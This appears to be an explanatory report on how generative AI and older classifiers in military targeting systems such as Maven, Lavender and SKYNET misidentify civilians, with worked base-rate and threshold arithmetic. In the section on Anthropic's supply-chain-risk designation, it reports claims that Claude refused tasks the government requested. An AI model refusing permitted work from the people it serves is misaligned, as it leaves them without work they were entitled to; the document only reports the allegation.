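# How generative AI fails in military sensing and targeting, and how civilians come to be misidentified

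## How generative models enter military sensing and targeting

Military targeting is the work of finding, choosing and striking the people and objects that an armed force wants to attack, and of assessing the result. The sequence from the first sensor data to the final damage report is the targeting pipeline, which militaries call the kill chain. Militaries have used computers in it for decades, and in the last few years they have added generative models, which produce new text, images or other data. Older programs only chose among fixed labels. Armed forces use generative models to summarise intelligence, sort through imagery and prepare material on possible targets. The models mostly run inside decision-support systems, which gather intelligence and recommend targets or actions to the people who formally decide.

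Such a pipeline can miss a real target or produce a false positive, in which it labels a civilian or civilian object as a military target. Generative components add new ways to produce false positives. But much of what the press calls AI targeting uses older classifiers, manually maintained databases, or simple rules. Errors in these systems can need different remedies, since fixing a bad translation, for example, does not correct an outdated database entry.

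### Lawful targets

The law of armed conflict divides people into combatants and civilians. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel. Everyone else is a civilian, and the law forbids attacking civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A baker loses this protection while he fires a mortar, but not by selling bread to soldiers. Lawyers still disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group that has no regular army, and for how long.

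Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives the standard definition of a military objective and classes all other objects as civilian. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the basic duty of distinction as binding.

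These categories depend on conduct and use, which change and which a camera often cannot record. A barracks can become a school with no change to the building's structure. Even when a detector correctly identifies a man with a rifle, he may be a policeman, a night watchman or a shepherd rather than a combatant.

### How the models produce an answer

A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each label on a list that its makers fixed in advance. An object detector does the same for regions of a picture, drawing a box around each and attaching a label such as "vehicle" and a score. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought such detectors into drone surveillance from 2017, shows how coarse the list can be. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the programme, says that practised human screeners could tell a weapon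 on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, while the early algorithms could not. Sometimes the evidence was only three pixels. Microsoft, one of the suppliers, cut its labels to two, people and vehicles, although the aim had been to tell men, women and children apart. Manson adds that this early case does not represent today's algorithms. Lavender, the Israeli system that at one point identified 37,000 potential targets according to Vision of Humanity, is also non-generative.

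A large language model (LLM) has no such list of answers. It produces text by predicting what comes next. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token *i* in its vocabulary the model computes a score *z*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The system picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's weights by training it on very large amounts of text, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. They then adjust the model using examples of good answers and ratings.

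Suppose the text so far reads "the men are carrying", and the model gives "rifles" a probability of 0.41, "tools" 0.33 and "pipes" 0.11. A system that always picks the most likely token will print "the men are carrying rifles". The reader gets a statement with no sign of doubt, although the model gave 59 per cent of the probability to other words. The 0.41 is the probability of the word "rifles" coming next in that context, not the chance that the men have rifles. No step in generating the text checks the finished sentence against what the men are actually carrying.

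A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Usually, the software cuts the image into small square patches, an encoder turns each patch into a string of numbers, and a further layer maps those numbers into the space that the language model uses for words. The model then generates text with the same token-by-token loop. Its description therefore depends on the pixels, the wording of the prompt and the language patterns it learned in training. A prompt that asks which weapons the men are carrying by itself makes the model more likely to name a weapon. When the output contains something that the input does not support, engineers call it a hallucination.

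People who write fluently and in detail usually know what they are describing. An analyst who writes "two men unloading launch tubes" has normally seen launch tubes. A generative model can produce the same sentence just as fluently from a sharp image, a blurred one, or a leading prompt, and when it adds "high confidence", that phrase is generated text too. These models are right often enough for busy staff to want them, but the fluency of a description is not evidence of whether it is correct. A two-label detector errs by leaving out detail, whereas a VLM can add detail that was not in the image.

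### One target through six stages

In outline, a targeting pipeline has six stages: data gathering, surveillance, identification, target selection, strike and assessment. AI can be used in more than one of them. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project by the AI Now Institute and the monitoring group Airwars, illustrates how AI is changing every aspect of war. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, describes an AI kill chain as different types of algorithm "chained together", each with its own flaws, which "feed into one another".

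In an invented case that illustrates the chain, a walled yard with a long shed stands on the edge of a town. A militia kept rockets there five years ago but has since left, and a farmers' cooperative now uses the shed for seed, fertiliser and irrigation pipe.

Data gathering starts with existing records. A military database lists the yard as a rocket store because an analyst entered that five years ago, without AI, and nobody has changed it. In a newly intercepted phone call, the cooperative's manager complains about the price of seed and says that the pipes will come after dark. One model transcribes the audio and another translates the text. Modern systems for both jobs are commonly generative, meaning that they produce sentences token by token. The local word covers both "pipe" and "tube", so the translation model has to output one or the other, and it produces "the tubes will come after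 dark". An LLM then condenses this call and forty others into a paragraph that leaves out the complaint about seed.

In drone surveillance, older, non-generative programs detect each person and vehicle in the video and join the detections into paths. Generative models can also be used here to sharpen blurred images, which they do by filling in detail typical of the images they trained on. If a man has something three pixels wide across his shoulder, the enhanced picture may show a clean-edged tube, and a later viewer cannot tell which details came from the camera.

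The identification stage combines the separate streams, which engineers call sensor fusion. A VLM receives a still from the video, with a prompt to describe activity at a suspected rocket store, and produces "several men unloading long cylindrical objects consistent with munitions". The analyst now has a file entry, a phone call and a picture that all agree, but they are less independent than they look. The five-year-old entry supplied the prompt's wording, the prompt pushed the description towards munitions, and the word "tubes" in the phone call was a translation model's choice between two meanings.

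Target selection ranks the yard among hundreds of candidates and pairs it with a weapon. Much of this relies on rules and records, including a no-strike list of protected sites, which omits the cooperative, and tables that estimate the reach of a blast. An LLM can do the ranking or draft the paragraph that justifies it. That paragraph is the part a lawyer or commander with little time is most likely to read, and here it repeats "rocket store" without the date of the entry. They may then approve the target because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

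The strike needs no generative component. The missile flies to a set of coordinates by satellite and inertial navigation, so it hits the shed exactly, whether or not the shed was identified correctly.

For the assessment, a satellite photographs the yard again, and a change-detection program compares the before and after images and marks a collapsed roof. Some of the fertiliser has exploded, which the drone recorded as a second blast. An LLM that drafts the damage report from the strike file writes "secondary explosion consistent with stored munitions". Once that sentence enters the database, the next analyst will find the yard listed as a confirmed rocket store.

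### Maven and its documented uses

Current technology could readily perform every step in the yard's story. It is harder to establish which steps happen in real operations. The fullest record concerns the Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses to combine intelligence feeds and manage targets. It grew out of Project Maven, in which Google was an early partner until it withdrew after more than 3,000 employees protested. The data company Palantir then built the interface now in use. Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots, each with its coordinates, its elevation, what stands there and whether it is friend or foe.

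The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that Maven fuses more than 150 data inputs and sits between the first intelligence and the later stages of human review. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays reporting by the trade outlet DefenseScoop, lists computer vision and object detection from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data. Most of that is detection and record-keeping, so a reader cannot tell from the words "Maven identified the target" whether a generative model was involved.

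Use of Maven has spread fast. By the end of March 2026 it had more than 25,000 accounts across every US combatant command, according to Manson. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon moved that month to make it a "program of record", which streamlines its adoption across the military. About 5,500 Marines used it in a single month before a 1 October licence opened it to every command in the service, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). NATO bought the system in 2025 for its supreme headquarters in Europe and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, although Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces.

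The attraction is speed. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has claimed a much larger saving. In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning for about a thousand targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person planned for twice as many in Iran in two weeks. His figures, which come from the company that sells Maven, imply that the labor per target fell more than a thousandfold. People involved in a Pentagon review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations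 in the Middle East. They did not attribute the gain to a generative model in particular.

Terrill also cites officials' statements that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, about one every three minutes, and that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need a full eight-hour shift to read that much. Whatever share of those pages LLMs summarise, nobody is checking most of the summaries against the originals.

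Officials have publicly confirmed that AI tools sift data for targeting and that commercial LLMs run on Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026, in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, that a "variety of advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has named models but not the tasks they perform.

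Anonymous sources, including former defence officials and contractors, described the models' tasks to the BBC in a story that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said analysts used Maven to organise satellite imagery and drone footage, and the data then went into Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, and into other LLMs "for tasks such as identifying potential military targets". One source, to whom Palantir had demonstrated Maven, said officials frequently used the technology to compile the one-page briefs that go up the chain of command. This is the nearest public account to the identification and selection stages of the invented yard. It does not establish whether the models processed the images themselves, in which case a VLM could misread one, or only the labels and text that other software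 had attached to them, in which case an LLM could repeat a detector's mistake.

The evidence for other roles comes from what vendors offer. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reported in June 2025 that Anthropic advertised Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security customers, as better at handling classified material and at languages and dialects "critical to national security". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists translation among the military uses of AI. Neither source establishes that a machine translation has ever put a site on a target list. There is no comparable public account of generative image enhancement in live targeting.

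Tracing a model's part in a particular attack is harder still. A US military spokesperson told reporters that the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says AI's role is also unclear in the American strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

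### The models in use after the break with Anthropic

Until 2026, Maven's generative AI was mainly Claude. Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024 to bring Claude to the US government, and Michael later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The arrangement broke down because the department wanted Claude for all lawful uses and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military used Claude in that attack (cited in Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*).

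In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to update the model and partly on instances in which Claude had supposedly refused tasks the government requested. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

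Accounts differ on when Claude left Maven. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved to other models, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said that Claude was still embedded in Maven, and still in use for intelligence and for operations against Iran, in the week before 5 October, when the Pentagon announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael spoke on the record but had an interest in showing a clean break. The BBC had several sources, mostly outside the department, and does not say how many had direct knowledge of that final week. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play", which makes a slow and patchy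 removal plausible.

Michael's latest statement is narrower than the October announcement. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon uses Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it isn't used for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange, in which he also said that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications". The ban he describes is wider than the two objections in other accounts, and it is hard to reconcile with the reports of Claude's long use inside a battlefield management system.

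As of late November 2026, the models that an official has named as being on Maven are OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon also has a contract with Google, but Michael did not say that its Gemini model is on Maven. OpenAI says its contracts exclude directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It says its role is to help inform decisions, "not make them alone". That wording would still allow a model to describe a building, summarise a phone call or rank a list, as long as a person makes the decision.

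The change of supplier matters because models differ in their training and in their errors. A test of Claude on drone imagery would be a poor guide to how often Grok mistakes a civilian site for a military one in the same footage. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He was describing preference and speed, and a model can do well on both while its rate of false positives rises.

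## Why a system with high accuracy can still mislabel many civilians

The number of civilians that a targeting system mislabels depends on the population it searches as well as on the quality of the system. When fighters are rare, a system that mislabels only a small share of civilians can still mislabel more civilians than there are fighters. This follows from the relative sizes of the two groups, so it applies equally to generative models, older classifiers and human analysts.

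### From accuracy to precision

The calculation needs three quantities. The base rate, π, is the share of the people examined who really are targets. Sensitivity, s, is the share of those targets that the system flags. Specificity, c, is the share of civilians that it correctly leaves unflagged, which makes 1 − c the false positive rate. Among N people the system therefore flags Nπs targets and N(1 − π)(1 − c) civilians. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are targets, and N cancels out of it:

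precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

Suppose that a territory has 1,000,000 inhabitants, that 3 per cent of them are fighters, and that every fighter is a lawful target. A system with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters and 97,000 of the 970,000 civilians. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 27,000 / 124,000, or 22 per cent. Nearly four in five of the people it flags are civilians, although it classifies 90 per cent of the population correctly. A program that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 97 per cent, because 97 per cent of the population are civilians.

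Raising specificity to 99 per cent cuts the number of flagged civilians to 9,700 and lifts precision to 74 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent precision with the same sensitivity would take a specificity of about 99.7 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to detecting damaged buildings. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a study of software that looks for damage in pictures of city structures, works through a case in which 5 per cent of the structures are damaged. Even if the software misses no damage, 90 per cent precision requires a false positive rate below 0.58 per cent.

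Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, does not carry over from one setting to another with a different base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a non-generative risk score for criminal defendants. In data where 17.3 per cent of defendants went on to violent reoffending, 47 per cent of flagged defendants did. Evidence of the same strength would give a precision of 12 per cent at a base rate of 3 per cent, and 8 per cent at 2 per cent. Tests of image models can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of military vehicles and 90 per cent of civilian ones. Its precision is 90 per cent on a test collection in which half the vehicles are military, but below 1 per cent over a city where one vehicle in a thousand is.

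The phrase "error rate" can mean two things. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a mathematical study of mass screening, uses "false positive rate" for the share of innocent people whom a system flags. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, a legal study, gives worked examples in which the rate is the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the invented territory, an error rate of 10 per cent means 22 per cent precision by Pollanen's definition and 90 per cent by Wolf's. Longreads (2024) relays the reporter Yuval Abraham's account that Lavender made "errors" in about 10 per cent of cases. Anyone who cites that figure has to establish which kind of error it measures.

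*SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of slides that the US National Security Agency dated June 2012, describes a programme from before generative AI that searched through about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. It used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to analyse calling and travel patterns. At a threshold that missed half the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. Extra training examples cut that rate to 0.008 per cent.

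Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that 0.18 per cent of everyone in the search is about 99,000 people. The lower rate still gives 4,400. The slides do not include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 and the classifier found half, couriers would make up about 0.5 per cent of the people it flagged at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower one.

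These are names on a list, and being on it does not mean a person was attacked. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* cautions that nobody outside the agency knows what it did with the results, and that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat. The title of Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* therefore goes well beyond what the slides show, and SC Magazine judged the claim improbable.

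### Lowering the threshold to get more targets

A classifier usually returns a score, and its operators decide how high the score must be before they treat someone as a target. A lower threshold finds more fighters but also mislabels more civilians. In the table, the middle row is the 90/90 system from above, and the other rows show roughly what the same system would produce at other thresholds if its scores followed bell curves.

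| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 99% | 18,000 | 9,700 | 65% |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| Loose | 98% | 70% | 29,400 | 291,000 | 9% |

The overall precision overstates the share of fighters among the names added by each change. Moving from strict to middle adds 9,000 fighters and 87,300 civilians, so only 9 per cent of the new names are fighters. Moving on to loose adds 2,400 fighters and 194,000 civilians, or about one fighter in every 82 new names. When a commander asks for a longer list, the extra names come from the part of the ranking where fighters are rarest.

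A strict threshold also has a military disadvantage, because it misses real targets. Wolf imagines a profile where 99 per cent of the people who match it fully are real targets, but only half of all real targets match it fully. Accepting a 90 per cent match would catch more real targets but endanger more civilians. The law does not specify the right threshold. On Wolf's reading of Additional Protocol I, a state may consider military disadvantages when it decides which checks on a target are feasible. But it cannot weigh those disadvantages against civilian lives unless it has measured how false positives change with the threshold.

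Pollanen shows that a system can flag many innocent people even when it requires many separate signs of guilt. In Pollanen's example, a surveillance system watches 1,000 indicators, such as visits to certain places, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but matching any 15 of the 1,000 is far more likely. Innocent people match five on average, and about one in 4,400 matches at least 15, so a system with that threshold would produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. If the system's owners double the indicators to 2,000 and leave the threshold at 15, the number of false alerts rises to about 83,000.

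DNA databases avoid the problem because the chance of a coincidental match is around one in a trillion, so even a search of a million profiles is unlikely to produce one. Coincidental matches are much more likely in phone and travel records. Pollanen's model assumes that indicators are independent and equally likely to match, and Pollanen had no operational surveillance data to test it with, so the figure of 226 only illustrates the mechanism.

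Scores can also look like probabilities when they are not. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and Fortune (2024) writes that the score depended on how many characteristics of known operatives a person matched. Wolf interprets the score as the probability that the person is an operative. But a count of matching characteristics can be read as a probability only after someone has checked what share of the people at each score really are operatives. Even a well-calibrated score becomes inaccurate when the proportion of fighters in the population changes. If developers calibrate a model on a dataset that is half fighters, a score of "90 per cent" corresponds to a probability of 22 per cent in a population where 3 per cent are fighters.

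When a VLM answers in prose, no one sets a numerical threshold, so the wording of the prompt partly determines how readily the model reports an object. "List anything that could be a weapon" is a looser test than "list only objects that are clearly weapons". An analyst who rewords the prompt can shift both sensitivity and specificity without anyone recording a change in threshold.

### Real and false corroboration

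Independent confirmation can greatly increase precision. Suppose a second source checks the 124,000 people flagged by the first, and it too correctly classifies 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians. It would flag 24,300 of the 27,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 97,000 civilians as fighters. Precision would rise from 22 to about 71 per cent, and a third such source would raise it to 96 per cent.

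This works only if the second source's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, and agreement between the two doesn't show whether they are. If the second source only repeats the first, it confirms all 27,000 fighters and all 97,000 misidentified civilians, and precision stays at 22 per cent. Partial copying falls in between. If half of its reports are copied and half are independent, the second source confirms 25,650 fighters and 53,350 civilians, for a precision of 32 per cent.

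In defense of its tools, the Israeli military told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that its targeting becomes more accurate as it gets better at combining separate items of intelligence. According to The Conversation, it has also described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Cross-referencing improves accuracy when the sources are independent. The military did not say in either statement where each piece of information came from, so the statements don't show whether its sources were independent.

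Routine office work can make one source look like several. Suppose an informant tells one agency that a man keeps weapons at home, and the agency files a report in a shared database. An analyst at a second agency reads the report and writes an assessment that doesn't mention the informant. An LLM then summarises both documents as "two agencies report weapons at the address". A clerk saves the summary, so the next search returns three documents. All three rest on the claim of one informant, who may have had a grudge against the man.

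Shared databases could make one source look like several long before LLMs, but LLMs make the repetition harder to spot because they easily reword text. When two human reports contain the same odd phrase, an attentive reader may suspect that one copied the other, and a rewritten summary removes that clue. Asking the same model twice does not provide independent confirmation either, since both answers depend on the same training and the same picture. Even separate instruments can share a cause of error. A video camera and a radar may both correctly record long metal tubes on a truck, and both lead an analyst to identify munitions when the load is irrigation pipe.

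Long observation has the same weakness. Pollanen estimates that 365 daily observations of a person are worth only about six independent ones if habits persist for around 30 days. The figure is rough, but repeated sightings of the same habit do add less evidence than independent observations would. If a man drives past a militia office every morning for a year because he works next door, the later sightings add little to the first.

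Errors also accumulate along the pipeline. Wolf distinguishes between deciding which classes of people may be attacked, classifying an individual as a member of such a class, and later identifying and locating that individual. Care at one step does not repair a mistake at another. In 1999 NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the attackers took it for a different building, so any care they had taken over the legal status of the intended target did not protect the embassy. Errors also combine when an army takes a person from the list with 74 per cent precision and tracks him by a phone that he is carrying nine times in ten. The chance that the strike hits the flagged person and that he is a fighter is about 67 per cent.

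### Why appearance and contacts do not settle legal status

In practice, a system looks for features that tend to go with being a fighter, although the calculations so far have assumed that it looks for fighters themselves. Wolf calls the facts that make someone a lawful target "legally determinative features" and contrasts them with proxies, which only correlate with those facts. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that membership. Uniforms work very well as a proxy in a war between regular armies. Members of many armed groups do not wear them, so analysts and software rely on combinations of weaker signs.

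Age and sex are the crudest of these. Suppose men of fighting age make up a quarter of the invented territory's population and include all the fighters. Selecting only these men raises the share of fighters in the pool from 3 to 12 per cent, but leaves 220,000 civilian men in it. If a system has already used age and sex, a human who confirms that the target is a man adds almost no information. Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, warns that unrepresentative training data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants.

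Innocent explanations for a person's contacts and movements are often more common than guilty ones. Wolf cites press reports that Israel treated being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones often and changing address often as possible signs of membership of a militant group. But civilians also change address because of bombardment, and a militant's cousins and neighbours may well be in a group with him. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of a system that links a person to a fighter because they went to the same school.

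Location also distorts the results, because armies watch some places more closely than others. Pollanen compares two districts, each with 100,000 innocent people, under a rule that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 indicators. If each indicator has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching an innocent person, the rule produces about 1,400 false alerts. In the more closely watched district, where that chance is 2 per cent, it produces about 32,300. A fourfold increase in the chance of a match therefore leads to about 23 times as many false alerts.

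A system must also interpret the clothing and objects in a picture. Just Security, in a legal analysis of such systems, describes how assumptions turn an assortment of pixels into "that person is holding a gun", and asks how many children with sticks were in the training data, if any. A better camera makes it easier to tell a stick from a gun, but it doesn't establish the legal status of a man holding a real gun.

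Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes how generative models could help to tell combatants from civilians or recognise a soldier who is surrendering. An older detector finds a person and an object, whereas a model that handles both images and text can describe the relation between them and suggest why people are running towards something. Boulanin adds that robust methods for measuring the reliability of such models are lacking. Even an accurate description is also limited to what the video shows. A video of a man firing a mortar shows the conduct that makes him a target, but a video of the same man carrying a sack does not show whether he belongs to an armed group.

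### Labels that nobody verified

Developers can measure a system's sensitivity and specificity only if they already know who is a fighter. Courts and hospitals usually learn eventually who reoffended or who had the disease. In war, developers may never find out who was a fighter, so they rely on an assumption instead.

The SKYNET slides give unusually open details of how the classifier was trained and tested. The analysts had seven known courier phones. They trained the classifier on six, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each phone. With only seven tests, one extra hit or miss would change the measured sensitivity by 14 percentage points. They assumed that phones drawn at random belonged to non-targets. To get more examples of couriers, they took phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel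 patterns. A report about a courier can also include the number of his brother or his taxi driver. The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent comes from the classifier trained with these added examples.

The slides report that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning that the agency was collecting intelligence on them, and present this as evidence that the method worked on the full population. The overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but it shows that the classifier's results matched earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong, and it leaves the other 479 phones unexplained. One of the top scorers belonged to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. The slide labels him both a member of al-Qaeda and an Al Jazeera employee, but gives no evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

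Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model, as Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reports. He told SC Magazine that the random forest itself was a good algorithm. A good algorithm will still learn whatever errors its labels contain. The dataset for Lavender reportedly included some Palestinian civil defence workers, according to Fortune. If its makers labelled those workers as operatives, the system would have learned to treat the habits of rescue crews as signs of an operative.

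Strikes can make the training labels worse. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people from the 74 per cent list, killing 740 fighters and 260 civilians, and records everyone it meant to hit as a fighter. The system's precision, calculated from these records, is then 100 per cent. If developers add the records to the training data, 26 per cent of the new "fighters" are civilians, and the next version will rate people who live like those civilians as more likely to be fighters. Its score on a test drawn from the same records may well improve. Few people investigate those whom the system did not flag, so the records contain little that could correct it. A damage report that an LLM drafts from the strike file, as in the story of the yard, can reinforce the same errors.

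Militaries do not publish enough about retraining to establish how often this happens, and record-keeping varies. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an internal Israeli list of militants that is kept more carefully than the records in the example. A source familiar with the list said that the army attaches a specific piece of intelligence to the name of every operative it is sure it killed. This makes a check possible in principle, but it guards against the loop only if the intelligence is separate from whatever put the person on the target list.

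### Pre-screening and the comparison with human analysts

Defenders of these systems reasonably object to the 22 per cent figure on the grounds that no sensible army would screen a whole population and bomb everyone the system flags. Analysts start with people they already suspect. If half of a group are fighters, the 90/90 system has 90 per cent precision within it and doesn't produce the list of 97,000 civilians.

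Scoring only people who are already under suspicion can make a system more precise, provided that the suspicion rests on evidence the system does not use again. If analysts selected the group by its phone contacts and the system then scores phone contacts, the second step mostly repeats the first. The system must also keep its false positive rate low within this group, which is harder than in the general population because the civilians in it are the ones who resemble fighters. If their false positive rate is 40 per cent instead of 10, precision drops from 90 to 69 per cent. A system that scores nearly everyone, as the NSA slides describe and as sources have said of Lavender, does not have the benefit of pre-screening unless other evidence narrows the list afterwards. How much human reviewers help to narrow it has to be tested by experiment.

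The same arithmetic applies to human analysts. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time and assesses everyone in the territory will also compile a list that is 78 per cent civilian. Wolf finds "no intrinsic reason" why a decision-support system must produce more false positives than people do. A model with 99 per cent specificity would flag a tenth as many civilians as an analyst with 90 per cent specificity reviewing the same names. Similarly, Lawfare blames the school strike in Iran on the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not on its use of AI.

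The comparison changes when the machine examines more people than the analysts could. Consider a team with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity that has time for 1,000 suspects, half of them fighters. It flags 450 fighters and 50 civilians. A system with the same sensitivity but 99 per cent specificity that screens all million inhabitants flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. The system is a tenth as likely to flag any given civilian it examines, but it flags 194 times as many civilians because it examines so many more. For this reason, Viveros Álvarez argues that even a proven low margin of error would leave thousands of civilians at risk, given how fast AI can supply targets. If an army used the system only on the team's 1,000 suspects, and the specificity remained 99 per cent, it would flag the same 450 fighters and only five civilians.

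## Laboratory tests on images

Calculating false positives requires measured error rates, which are easiest to obtain in a laboratory, where researchers know what each picture contains. Image models can add detail that the camera never recorded or mislabel something that it did. Restoration models, which sharpen poor pictures, are prone to adding detail. Vision-language models (VLMs) make both mistakes, and in a targeting pipeline a VLM may receive a picture that a restoration model has already changed.

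### Why a sharp restoration has to guess

Restoration includes super-resolution, which turns a coarse picture into a finer one; denoising, which removes random grain; and radar-to-optical translation, which turns a radar image into something like a photograph. In all three, the input lacks information that the output needs. Many different scenes could have produced the same input, and the software has to produce one output even though the input doesn't show which scene was there.

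In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) compared two standards for judging restored pictures. Distortion is the average difference between the restored picture and the true one. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored pictures, as a group, resemble real pictures. Software that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality but be useless. They proved that near the limit of what is possible, an algorithm can improve on one standard only by getting worse on the other, whatever the measure of distortion.

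If the measure is squared error, the best output is the average of all the scenes that fit the input, weighted by their probability. An average of sharp pictures is usually blurred. A realistic picture shows only one of the possible scenes, so its error is higher on average.

Suppose a man in a drone image is holding a dark blob that has a 30 per cent chance of being a rifle and a 70 per cent chance of being a tool. If a rifle counts as 1 and a tool as 0, a restorer that minimises squared error outputs 0.3, a grey smudge between the two shapes, and its expected error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A sampler, which picks one of the possible scenes at random according to its probability, produces a crisp rifle three times in ten and a crisp tool otherwise. Its error is 1 whenever the sample differs from the truth, so its expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Blau and Michaeli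 prove that the sampler's squared error is always exactly twice the minimum, because the truth and the sample are independent draws from the same set of possibilities and their variances add.

In 100 such pictures, the sampler draws about 30 rifles, about 21 of them in place of tools. An analyst who sees a crisp rifle should still put the chance that it is real at 30 per cent, because the software added the sharpness and removed the smudge that would have shown the uncertainty.

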